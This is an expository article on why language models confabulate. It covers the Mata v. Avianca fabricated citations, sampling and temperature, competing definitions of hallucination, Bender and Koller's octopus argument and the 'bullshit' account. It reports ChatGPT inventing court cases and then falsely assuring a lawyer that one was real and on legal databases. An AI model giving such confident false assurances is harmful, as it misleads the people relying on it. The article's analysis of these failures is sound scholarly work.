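# Confabulation and missing reference in deflationary accounts of language models

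## What is confabulation in a language model?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Sometimes it produces a fluent, confident statement that is false or is about something that doesn't exist. This is usually called "hallucination" or "confabulation". In the best-known example, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca in New York, filed a document on 1 March 2023 citing court decisions that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had made up.

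*Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), the judge's ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, describes how the lawyers came to cite nonexistent cases. Avianca had argued that Mata sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz wanted to reply that a bankruptcy had suspended the time limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine. He first asked for an argument and got one that cited no cases. He then typed "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT supplied them. Six of the decisions that the lawyers later gave the court do not exist. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on the legal databases Westlaw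 and LexisNexis. Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on Schwartz, a colleague and their firm.

*Varghese* is an invented entity, meaning a confabulation that names something that does not exist, but most of its parts are real. The three judges on the supposed panel are real, though one sits on a different court. The docket number belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*, and the volume and page lead to *J.D. v. Azar*. The text of *Varghese* also cites *Begier v. I.R.S.*, a real 1990 Supreme Court decision, for a point about bankruptcy that *Begier* does not discuss. This citation is a false detail, meaning a confabulation that misdescribes a real thing.

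It can be unclear whether a model has invented an entity or given false details about a real one. ChatGPT's text cites a 2008 appeals court decision called *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*. The Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 1996, on a different question. The 2008 decision could be described as an invented case or as the real case with the wrong court, year and subject, and nothing in the text settles which. The distinction is still worth keeping because only a false detail misdescribes something that exists.

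Fabricated citations have continued since *Mata*. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide that involve AI-fabricated material. Most of the decisions concern people who represented themselves. The count does not measure how often models err, because use of AI has also grown. In one survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

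### From tokens to a made-up case

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. In pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers run a very large amount of text through a neural network. At every position, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned from 8 million web pages, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (Pantsar and Fabry 2024, *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*).

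The size of each adjustment depends on a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. The penalty is about 1.39 if that probability was 0.25, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and zero if it was 1. The right token is simply the one that comes next in the text, so a sentence from a court record and a sentence from a courtroom novel count in the same way.

Truth still affects a model's predictions indirectly, because people write down many true things. *Language Without Propositions* (2026), a philosophical paper on why models hallucinate, gives the example "The capital of France is", where the most probable next token, "Paris", is also correct.

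Pretraining produces a network called a base model. To generate text with it, a program feeds in a prompt, gets the probabilities for the next token, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. The program usually samples, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which makes the writing more varied than always picking the most probable token. A setting called temperature controls how likely the program is to pick less probable tokens.

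Suppose the prompt is a sentence from a legal brief that stops just before a case name: "The court held that the airline's bankruptcy stopped the clock in". Suppose also that no court ever held this. To simplify the arithmetic, we can assume that each case name is a single token and that four names share all the probability.

| Continuation (none exists) | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
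| *Hartwell v. Meridian Airways* | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| *Osei v. Transpolar Air* | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| *Delacroix v. Solent Airlines* | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| *Lindqvist v. Norrland Air* | 0.10 | 0.03 |

At temperature 1 the program draws *Hartwell* in about 40 runs out of 100 and *Lindqvist* in about 10. The chance that two runs agree is 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10², or 0.30, so a second run gives a different case 70% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one (rounded in the table), which makes *Hartwell* more likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks *Hartwell* every time, but the case is still fictitious.

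No temperature setting helps, because every candidate is a name that fits the sentence but refers to no real case. If a real case had existed and appeared often in the training text, its name might have had a probability of 0.97, and the same procedure would nearly always have produced a correct citation. The procedure also explains why an invented case includes so many details. Once *Hartwell* is in the text, every later token depends on it, and a volume number, a court and a year usually follow a case name.

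The table omits the reply that there is no such case. Legal briefs rarely contain that sentence at that point, so a base model would give it very little probability. Post-training can change this. This later training uses example conversations, human ratings or checked answers to turn a base model into a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Pantsar and Fabry list accuracy among its aims, along with well-formed language and avoiding harmful output. Post-training adjusts the same network and shifts the same probabilities. If it raised the probability of "I know of no such case" to 0.5 and halved the other four, the program would output that reply in half its runs and an invented case in the rest.

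Nothing in this example is a malfunction. Pantsar and Fabry argue that a chatbot's factual mistakes are generally not bugs, since the software runs as its designers intended, and that a system that works by detecting general patterns is bound to make mistakes where content fits those patterns badly. NIST, the US standards body, takes a similar view in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which describes confabulation as a natural result of how generative models work. This shared view does not explain why a model assigns the probabilities it does, or what would have to change for it to assign different ones.

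### What counts as confabulation

In its broad sense, confabulation is fluent, confident output that is false or unsupported and that did not come from a source. This definition includes lucky guesses, because they are unsupported, and excludes errors that a model repeats from a source. For example, according to *Language Without Propositions*, the claim that humans use only 10% of their brains appears more often in large bodies of text than its correction. A chatbot that repeats the claim is reproducing someone else's mistake. *Varghese* counts as confabulation because nobody had ever written about it.

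Usage varies around this core. NIST counts any false content that a system presents with confidence, as well as output that contradicts the prompt or an earlier statement in the same conversation. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses a much narrower definition, intended to pick out errors that a statistical detector could find. It defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the random draws. In the paper's example, a model is asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, on one run and G12D on another, with identical instructions. The paper excludes errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong, "lies"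 in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalization, because it attributes these to different causes.

A later paper in the same line, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, defines confabulation partly by its cause, which is that the model lacks the knowledge to support an answer but produces one anyway. *Language Without Propositions* instead defines a confabulation as a fabricated claim that does not occur in the training set. This definition is close to the broad sense but hard to apply, since outsiders can seldom search the training set.

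Whether an output counts as a confabulation depends on the definition. Suppose a model gives *Hartwell* a probability of 0.97. It names the same nonexistent case in nearly every run, so repeated sampling would not show that the answer is arbitrary, and the narrow definition may not count it as a confabulation. That definition is reasonable for building a detector, but it excludes too much for asking how words relate to the world, because a case that no court decided is equally missing however often a model names it.

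The meaning of "hallucination" has shifted even more. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the word from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text, to summarization, where it covered any statement that the source does not support, even a true one. It later came to mean factual error in general. The paper, first circulated in December 2025, proposes defining hallucination as inaccurate world modelling that a user can observe. An evaluator first specifies a reference world, which is whatever counts as true, such as a document, a database or the rules of a game. The evaluator also specifies which information is in view and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

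Two examples from Liu and colleagues match the two kinds of confabulation. The statement that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature gives a false detail about a real prize, which went to Jon Fosse. The statement that the capital of Freedonia is Freedstadt gives an invented city to a country that exists only in a Marx Brothers film. Liu and colleagues mark the second statement as false, but they mark the claim that Freedonia has two million people as unknown. The evaluator therefore decides how to treat statements about things that do not exist by choosing the reference world. Although Liu and colleagues use the phrase "world modelling", their formal definition only compares claims in the output with a reference, and a system with no inner model could fail that comparison.

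Several authors think "hallucination" is a bad term. A hallucination is a perceptual experience without a stimulus, and Pantsar and Fabry point out that there is no evidence that chatbots have perceptual experiences. Writing also differs from perceiving in that it is something a system does rather than something that happens to it. *Language Without Propositions* adds that the word makes the problem look like a rare glitch, as if the model had the truth and misperceived it, but keeps the term because it is customary.

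"Confabulation" has critics too. The technology writer Benj Edwards recommended the term in 2023 because people who confabulate fill gaps in memory without intending to deceive, and chatbots also fill gaps with plausible words. Pantsar and Fabry reply that chatbots have no personal past to misremember, and that human confabulation helps people make sense of their lives. This seems right as an objection to the metaphor, but it has less force against "confabulation" as a label for a kind of output, which a reader can identify by checking facts and sources without a theory of how the model produced it. Using the label this way leaves open whether the clinical study of human confabulation can teach us anything about language models.

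### Form, reference and grounding

Philosophical explanations of confabulation use two further terms, form and reference. Form is the observable side of language, such as letters on a page or sounds in the air, apart from what it is about. Reference is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it stands for. The name "Avianca" has a form, seven letters in a certain order, and refers to an airline. "*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*" has the form of a case name, but there is no decision for it to refer to. Pretraining on text supplies a vast amount of form, but it is disputed whether it can also supply reference.

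People use "grounding" in at least three senses in this debate. One is semantic grounding, which is whatever links a system's words or inner states to the things they are about. Another is epistemic grounding, which is the evidence or source that supports a statement. A text can easily have one without the other. When Mata's lawyers wrote about Avianca, their words were about a real airline, but they had no good evidence for what they told the court about the law. A clerk who copies an accurate record in a script they cannot read produces a well-supported text without knowing what it is about.

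Engineers use "grounding" in a third sense. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program fetches documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, and the model composes its answer from them. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes this as a technique that "grounds" answers in a pre-approved set of sources. This kind of grounding is meant to base answers on evidence, but it can fail. In the Freedonia example, the country is fictional and has no capital according to the retrieved page, but the output names a capital anyway. Even when retrieval works, it adds more text to the prompt, so it does not obviously give the model's words any new link to the things they name.

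Deflationary accounts hold that language models do not understand or mean what they output, while inflationary accounts hold that in some real sense they do. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a deflationary article for general readers, describes ChatGPT's production of humanlike text as "never directly tied to the world". Many deflationists think this missing tie explains why models fabricate. Anyone who thinks the tie exists has to explain fabrications such as *Varghese* in some other way.

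## How does the stochastic-parrot account get from form to fabrication?

From 2020 on, the linguist Emily Bender and several co-authors developed the best-known argument that fabrication comes from a missing tie to the world. In the first paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. That paper is not about fabrication. Bender connected its argument with made-up facts later, while criticizing plans to use language models for web search.

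### Meaning as a relation

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between form and something that isn't language. They write it as M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, or what speakers want to get across. M contains the pair (e, i) if a speaker can use expression e to evoke intent i. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

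Intents are about things outside language. Someone who asks for Malala Yousafzai's date of birth wants a fact about a person. Intents can also be about a hypothetical world, so fiction has meaning in this sense too.

A further relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, the part that stays the same from one use to the next. Bender and Koller don't choose among linguists' theories of conventional meaning and require only that it have an interpretation, such as a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world. A speaker picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits their intent. The listener recovers that meaning and then works out the intent from the situation. In one of their examples, the advice "Never ask two China trips to the same party", the words conventionally describe journeys, and the listener has to work out that the speaker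 means people just back from China.

Their main claim is that text carries too little signal to learn either relation. A corpus contains the expressions but not the intents and conventional meanings that go with them, and adding more text doesn't help. They cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who pointed out that someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn what Chinese words mean from definitions written in Chinese. Harnad used the term "symbol grounding problem" for the difficulty of linking symbols to things and not just to other symbols.

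These definitions don't connect meaning with truth. Bender and Koller warn readers not to confuse communicative intent with facts about the world, because speakers can be mistaken or can lie. Mata's lawyers meant what they told the court about *Varghese*, but it was false. The definitions also leave open whether a lack of meaning leads to falsehood. Reference is only part of what is missing, according to the paper. A system could link "Avianca" to the airline and still have no intent to communicate.

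### The octopus test

The paper's main illustration is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns. Over time it learns to predict B's replies and notices which words appear in similar contexts. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

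At first A and B's usual small talk continues, and O may well go undetected, because such messages are mainly social and only have to be coherent. This stage is meant to show that fluent conversation is possible without understanding.

Next A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks about B's experience with it. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it couldn't build the device even if it had a way to work underwater. But the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may accept the reply as meaningful, and Bender and Koller conclude that A alone gives it meaning.

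Finally a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no stock reply that helps. The example is meant to show that a lack of meaning eventually affects behaviour. In the paper's words, O's use of language "will eventually diverge" from that of a speaker who can ground it.

Only the bear stage predicts a failure, and it's a poor test of meaning because, as Bender and Koller themselves note, the task also takes reasoning and creative thinking. An octopus that knew exactly what "stick" refers to might still be unable to help.

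O doesn't confabulate anywhere in the story either, since "Cool idea, great job!" isn't a false claim about catapults. But a small change to the story would make O confabulate. If A asked how far B's catapult threw a coconut, and B used to answer such questions with a distance, O would send a distance too, although there is no catapult. This version is much closer to ChatGPT's invented court cases, but it isn't in the paper.

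Bender and Koller argue that O couldn't keep up the deception forever, however much text it had seen, because people constantly form new intents and O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. This argument doesn't quite work, because they have already allowed O to generalize from words that occur in similar contexts, and a system that generalizes doesn't need a stored response for every message. It will sometimes generalize wrongly, but we can't tell from the story how often.

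Two shorter thought experiments isolate meaning better. In one, engineers train a language model on all the Java code on GitHub, without any record of what the programs do, and then ask it to run a program. In the other, they train a model on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photos, and then ask it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are unfair and say that this is their point, because the unfairness comes from what the training data lack.

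Bender and Koller concede that a learner might get at the meaning of Java through the unit tests in GitHub code, which state what a program should output for a given input. But they argue that a developer would have to equip the learner to recognize unit tests, and that it would then have partial grounding as well as form. This makes "only form" harder to define, since the unit tests are themselves text.

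The paper also reports informal trials with GPT-2. When the prompt was a plea for help against a bear, the model replied "You're not going to get away with this!" For a longer version of the prompt, its suggestions included punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. Asked to complete "Three plus five equals", it gave seven, six, ten and five in four runs and no number in another. Bender and Koller argued that such sums were beyond any pure language model. They were wrong, because larger models with the same kind of pretraining soon added small numbers correctly. Training on form therefore can't have been why GPT-2 failed.

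### The parrot passage

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the source of the phrase "stochastic parrot", is mostly about the problems with building ever larger models, including energy use and biased training data. It also argues that a language model produces text without communicative intent or any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind, because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine has no ability to do so. The paper describes a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities and "without any reference to meaning", using "reference" in its everyday sense.

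Of these absences, the missing model of the world matters most for truth, but it is also the one that the given reason supports least. A learner who never shares thoughts with a listener may well fail to form intentions towards one, but might still be able to model the world. Someone could work out which towns a railway connects by studying enough timetables, even if nobody was trying to communicate with them.

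In the 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues worry more about what readers do with the text than about whether it is true. They reproduce a GPT-3 answer that gives a year of birth, a seat in parliament and a list of military commands for Dmitry Utkin, the leader of the Russian mercenary company Wagner Group. They present the answer as an example of coherent, on-topic text and don't discuss whether the details are correct. In their account, people make sense of language by imagining the person behind it, so they find meaning even when there is no such person.

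"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" comes closest to discussing fabrication when it describes machine translation as frequently inaccurate yet fluent. In its example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. But Bender and colleagues point out that a translation starts from something a person meant, so the mistranslated post did have intent behind it. They also say that one way to check for communicative intent is to ask whether the system, or the organization deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. A lack of accountability explains why nobody corrects a false statement before it reaches a reader, but not why the statement was false.

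### From manipulating form to making things up

Shah and Bender (2022) make the link to fabrication in *Situating Search*, a response to Google researchers who proposed replacing lists of search results with a language model that answers questions as an expert would. The researchers had listed models' tendency to make things up among the problems they still had to solve. Shah and Bender regard it as inherent to language models, which they describe as "prone to making stuff up" because the models are "not designed to express some underlying set of information in natural language".

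A weather program reads a temperature from a table and puts it into a sentence, so if the table contains 12 degrees, the sentence does too. On the stochastic-parrot account, a language model has no such table for its sentences to match. In the UW News interview *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022), Bender said that the model produces more text that fits the patterns in its training data.

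Shah and Bender also deny that correct answers show any reasoning. They write that a model that gets a question about arithmetic or time right merely "happened to synthesize relevant strings" from its training data. In a footnote, they go further and deny that models make things up, on the grounds that readers supply whatever meaning the strings have. Taken literally, the footnote conflicts with the main text, because a string with no meaning of its own can hardly be a false statement until somebody reads it as one.

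Bender (2024) puts the conclusion most strongly in the lecture slides *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, which say that when a chatbot used for search gives correct output, "this is just by chance". Bender argues that retrieving relevant documents doesn't fix the problem, because papier-mâché made from good documents is still papier-mâché. The slides add that a system that is right 95% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right 50% of the time. Bender's newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, explains that people will trust the more accurate system more and be less able to check the remaining 5%. "By chance" therefore can't mean that right and wrong answers are equally likely.

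Bender has applied the same view to current chatbots. The slides mention that chatbot makers also tune their systems to score well with human raters. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with ELIZA, a 1966 program that used simple rules to turn a user's statements into questions. The newer systems are more complex, but the article holds that at a fundamental level they too are "only manipulating linguistic form".

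### The argument step by step

None of these works sets out the whole argument in one place. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Pretraining uses only form. Bender and Koller state this, and it follows from how they define a language model.
2. Meaning links form to something outside language, and form alone carries too little signal to learn the link. Bender and Koller state this and defend it with the octopus.
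3. Post-training doesn't supply the missing link. A reader must supply the argument for this, although Bender asserts in 2026 that chatbots still only manipulate form.
4. So no communicative intent and no model of the world lie behind a chatbot's text. Bender and colleagues state this for language models in general.
5. The system therefore produces words that fit the preceding text, and doesn't express an underlying body of information. Shah and Bender state this.
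6. Words that fit the preceding text often add up to a false statement, or name something that doesn't exist. A reader must supply this.
7. Nothing else about the training text or the system keeps the output close to the truth. A reader must supply this too.
8. So the system fabricates, and when it is right, it is right by chance. Shah and Bender state the first half and Bender the second.

The premise about post-training needs more support. Bender and Koller say their argument does not apply to models trained on reading comprehension data, because such data specify how pieces of text relate in meaning and so go beyond form. Post-training on questions paired with checked answers looks similar, so anyone who uses their 2020 paper against today's chatbots has to explain why this training doesn't also go beyond form.

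Words that fit the context are false more often on some subjects than on others. "Paris" fits "The capital of France is" and is correct. The case names in the earlier example about the airline's bankruptcy all fit too, but none was real. We can't distinguish the true answer from the false ones with an argument about form alone, because the model produces them all in the same way.

The most demanding assumption is that nothing else keeps the output close to the truth. Bender and Koller nearly give it up. They discuss translation systems trained only on separate collections of text in two languages, and admit that such systems would seem to contradict their view if they became as accurate as systems trained on translated examples. They reply that accurate translation might not require understanding. But if a system can translate accurately without understanding, a lack of understanding doesn't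 by itself make output inaccurate, and the argument needs a reason why factual statements are different.

### A theorem about truth and training

*Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, 2023) gives the most formal version of the argument. It starts from the suggestion that models hallucinate because they don't interpret their training text semantically, for which it cites Bender and Koller among others.

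In this framework, every sentence ℓ describes exactly one state of the world, R(ℓ). The valuation V₀ gives a state the value 1 if it obtains in the actual world and 0 if it doesn't, so ℓ is true if V₀[R(ℓ)] = 1. A model learns a probability distribution from a corpus and, given a prompt, outputs the most probable sentence. The model is factual if all its outputs are true. It is faithful if its outputs always agree with its evidence, whether or not the evidence is right.

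The proof relies on the fact that training uses C but never V₀. With the corpus and prompt fixed, the model outputs the same sentence whichever valuation describes reality. Some valuations make that sentence false, and nothing the model has learned rules them out. So the most probable sentence is not guaranteed to be true. For example, Joe Biden won the 2020 US presidential election, but for some corpus and prompt the most probable sentence may be "Donald Trump won the 2020 US presidential election."

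A second theorem extends this to a corpus that contains only true sentences. Suppose three training sentences state that *Begier* was a Supreme Court case, that *Zicherman* was also one, and that the Court decided *Begier* in 1990. A model that generalizes might output "The Court decided *Zicherman* in 1990". The training sentences don't determine whether this is true, and it is false, because the Court decided *Zicherman* in 1996. Bouyamourn concludes that generating from the learned distribution doesn't preserve information about truth even when the corpus contains it. A new sentence can resemble true ones without meaning the same as any of them, and a model's ability to write new sentences makes this more likely.

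Bouyamourn proposes evidential closure, under which a system may output only claims it has evidence for, or paraphrases of those claims. He outlines a procedure called Learn-Babble-Prune. An engineer designates an online encyclopedia as the evidence and adds paraphrases of its sentences. A language model then generates a candidate answer, and the program prints it if it matches the evidence or a paraphrase. Otherwise, the program prints "I don't know."

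Bouyamourn says the theorems show that hallucination is always possible, not that models always hallucinate, so they imply nothing about how often it happens. The proof also keeps the corpus fixed while it varies the world. In reality the two change together. If Trump had won in 2020, newspapers would have printed different reports. A corpus can therefore be good evidence about the world even though the training procedure never checks a sentence against the world.

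The framework also assumes that language is unambiguous, and it treats sentences as whole units without analyzing the words in them. This removes the difference between a false detail and an invented entity. A sentence about what the court held in *Varghese* and a sentence that gives the wrong year for *Zicherman* both describe a state of affairs that doesn't obtain. The theorems therefore can't capture what is peculiar about a name that refers to nothing.

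More importantly, the proof doesn't depend on the model's ignorance of meaning. A lawyer who understood all three sentences about *Begier* and *Zicherman* perfectly, but had no other source, couldn't rule out the wrong year either. Both the lawyer and the model lack evidence about *Zicherman*, which is a failure of epistemic grounding, not semantic grounding. The remedy, Learn-Babble-Prune, fits this reading because it can work from text alone. Bouyamourn explains in a footnote that the writers of an encyclopedia have already learned about the world and put what they learned into words.

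### Fabrication as built in

Two papers from late 2025 also treat fabrication as more than a fixable defect, but they locate its source differently. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, blame the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Its self-attention mechanism updates each token's representation by mixing in information from other tokens, with weights that depend on the context. Tokens therefore relate only to other tokens, in what the paper calls a "flat" semantic space. Human understanding, by contrast, is anchored by time, mood and care, ideas the paper takes from the philosopher Martin Heidegger.

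Ackermann and Emanuilov add that training rewards text that resembles human writing, that later tuning rewards complete answers over refusals, and that the network must always produce another token. They call transformers "coherence engines". When a question can be answered only through contact with the world, the network produces a fluent falsehood.

Ackermann and Emanuilov's main example is a prompt stating that Aristotle learned about celestial motion from Galileo and asking how this influenced his philosophy. A model may accept the premise because the names and topics often occur together, although Galileo lived nearly two thousand years after Aristotle. They concede that the newest models are less likely to make this mistake, and attribute the improvement to filters laid over an unchanged architecture. They also concede that the same model often gives the right dates for both men when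 asked directly, which is harder to reconcile with their account. If the network can produce the dates, then it failed to use them in answering the other question, and a missing link to the world doesn't explain that failure.

The claim that a transformer cannot abstain is true only in the sense that it must produce a token at each step. Those tokens can still form a reply such as "I don't know", and post-training can make such replies more likely.

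Blaming the architecture also differs from Bender and Koller's argument, which covers any system trained only to predict text, whatever its design. They allow that a model trained on text paired with photos might learn some meaning. If self-attention is the problem, adding photos to a transformer's training shouldn't make much difference.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) uses category theory, the mathematics of how structures map onto one another, to compare two routes to an answer. For a person in situation h, P_human(h) is the set of propositions that an ideally informed human could draw from reliable content, and P_AI(h) is the set that a reader would take from the model's output. The output is sound if P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), and any proposition in P_AI(h) but not in P_human(h) is a hallucination. Like the broad sense of confabulation, this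 definition concerns whether a proposition is warranted, not whether it is true.

Floridi and colleagues call such failures intrinsic to the architecture and trace them to several sources, including the choice of training data, generalization in training, ambiguous prompts and random sampling. They also argue that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem without solving it. The models have no direct access to the world, but they use text whose words people have already connected to it.

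Floridi and colleagues don't derive hallucination from this lack of access. Their diagram includes an arrow for human experience of the world, with no counterpart on the model's side, but they say the arrow plays no part in their analysis of hallucination. Their view of grounding even makes the derivation harder, because a model that relies on borrowed grounding also lacks direct access to the world when it answers correctly. The lack of access therefore can't distinguish its false answers from its true ones.

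## What does calling the output "bullshit" add?

According to a second deflationary account, chatbots make things up because nobody designed them to convey truths, and the right word for their output is "bullshit", in a technical sense that comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

### The liar and the bullshitter

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, Frankfurt separates bullshitting from lying. A liar has to think he knows the truth, because he wants people to believe something else, and he has to fit his falsehood to the facts around it. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, so the falsity of a statement gives him no reason to make it or avoid it. He picks statements, or makes them up, to suit some other purpose.

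In one of Frankfurt's examples, Fania Pascal told the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a run-over dog, and he was disgusted. Pascal wasn't lying, since she didn't think her statement was false. On Frankfurt's reading, Wittgenstein was bothered because she had only the vaguest idea how a run-over dog feels and wasn't trying to get it right.

Bullshit can therefore be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing and is objectionable only because of how it was made. The bullshitter still misleads people about his aim by letting them think he is trying to report the facts.

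Frankfurt adds that a liar inserts one falsehood at one point, whereas a bullshitter is ready to "fake the context as well". *Varghese*, with its supporting detail, looks more like the work of a bullshitter. But token-by-token sampling also explains the detail, and sampling involves no attitude to truth.

Writers applied Frankfurt's idea to language models before ChatGPT existed. In *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (Nautilus, 2020), the philosopher Raphaël Millière called GPT-3 "an artificial bullshit engine" because it had neither an intention to deceive nor an intrinsic concern for truth. Millière also thought that GPT-3 might have acquired its own form of semantic competence, so his use of the label didn't depend on the claim that a model's words are meaningless.

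Wyatt's talk slides, *Output first*, list seven more uses from 2022 and 2023. One is *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting*, a 2023 Undark essay by the biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu. Their example is ChatGPT's claim that 2.5 billion people live on Mars. Like Pantsar and Fabry, they deny that such answers are malfunctions, and they reject "hallucination" and "confabulation" because both words imply a malfunction when used in medicine.

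### Soft and hard bullshit

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, gave the label its fullest defence in a 2024 paper. They also wrote the Scientific American article on AI's bullshitting. They notice that Frankfurt uses two different tests. In some places, bullshit requires only a lack of concern with truth. In others, the speaker must also be trying to deceive people about what he is doing. Pascal meets the first test but surely not the second, since she wasn't trying to fool Wittgenstein about how much she knew about dogs. Hicks, Humphries and Slater therefore define a general notion and two species:

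- Bullshit is any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
- Hard bullshit is bullshit that the speaker produces with the intention of misleading the audience about the speaker's agenda.
- Soft bullshit is bullshit without that intention.

Wyatt points out that "utterance" must mean assertion here. People who ask questions are also indifferent to the truth of what they utter, because questions aren't true or false, but that doesn't make their questions bullshit.

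Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT is at least a soft bullshitter whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to truth. If it does have intentions, it intends to be convincing, because its designers built it to continue a text in a likely, human-sounding way, and it is still indifferent to truth.

A true continuation is often a likely one, which might seem to count against the second case. The three philosophers accept that if people are right more often than chance, a model that imitates them will be too. But good human bullshitters also say many true things, because truth helps them convince. This reply improves on Bender's claim that a chatbot's correct output is "just by chance", because it allows for a model that is nearly always right even though no part of it is designed to make it right.

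The first case is weaker. A rock has no intentions either, and nobody thinks rocks bullshit. Hicks, Humphries and Slater answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text and appears to perform speech acts. But a calculator also displays results that look like claims, and it has no intention to convey truths. It would be odd to call a correct sum bullshit, presumably because engineers built the calculator to get sums right. If so, whether a device's output is bullshit depends on its design rather than its lack of intentions.

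To produce hard bullshit, ChatGPT would have to intend to mislead people about its agenda. Hicks, Humphries and Slater suggest two ways to find such an intention, one of which is to look at ChatGPT's function. Training resembles artificial selection, and some philosophers of mind hold that selection can give a thing a purpose, as natural selection gave hearts the purpose of pumping blood. Training selected ChatGPT for imitating human speech, so its purpose would be to pass for a normal conversation partner with beliefs and an agenda. If it has neither, it deceives us about what it is doing.

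The other way is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and wants to predict what it will do. Hicks, Humphries and Slater admit that the case for hard bullshit depends on controversial views about mind and meaning.

The argument from function also depends on the stage of training. Pretraining selects for likely text, but post-training can also select for accuracy, which by the same reasoning would give a model a purpose that involves truth. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, uses several theories of function to argue that the three philosophers' critique has implausible implications. One is the philosopher Larry Wright's theory that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Companies keep running chatbots partly because many of the answers are correct, so on Wright's theory giving correct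 answers could be part of a chatbot's function.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that even if ChatGPT isn't a hard bullshitter, it is a "bullshit machine" in the hands of users who don't care about truth, such as a student who hands in an essay that ChatGPT wrote. This description fits *Mata v. Avianca* less well, because Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case.

### True output and rival words

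Hicks, Humphries and Slater hold that a chatbot's output is bullshit even when it is true. A model predicts the next token in the same way whether it produces a correct answer like "Paris" or an invented court case like *Varghese*, so if one is bullshit, the other is too.

This is also their main reason for rejecting "hallucination". The Scientific American article discusses Shakespeare's Macbeth, who sees a dagger that isn't there. Macbeth's eyesight normally connects him to the world, but here it has failed. Nothing comparable fails when ChatGPT invents a court case, because on their view it never represents the world.

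They object to "confabulation" on similar grounds, since the word suggests that a model fills gaps when it is wrong and remembers when it is right. That is a fair criticism of using the word for a special process, but not of using it as a label for a kind of output.

But a label that covers all output can't explain why some of it is false. It also doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. Wyatt takes this second objection from the philosophers Gunkel and Coghlan and illustrates it with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exists. In the other, Anthropic's chatbot Claude reviews a draft paper and identifies real flaws that the paper's author had missed. Most people would call only the list bullshit, but Hicks, Humphries and Slater have to apply the word to both.

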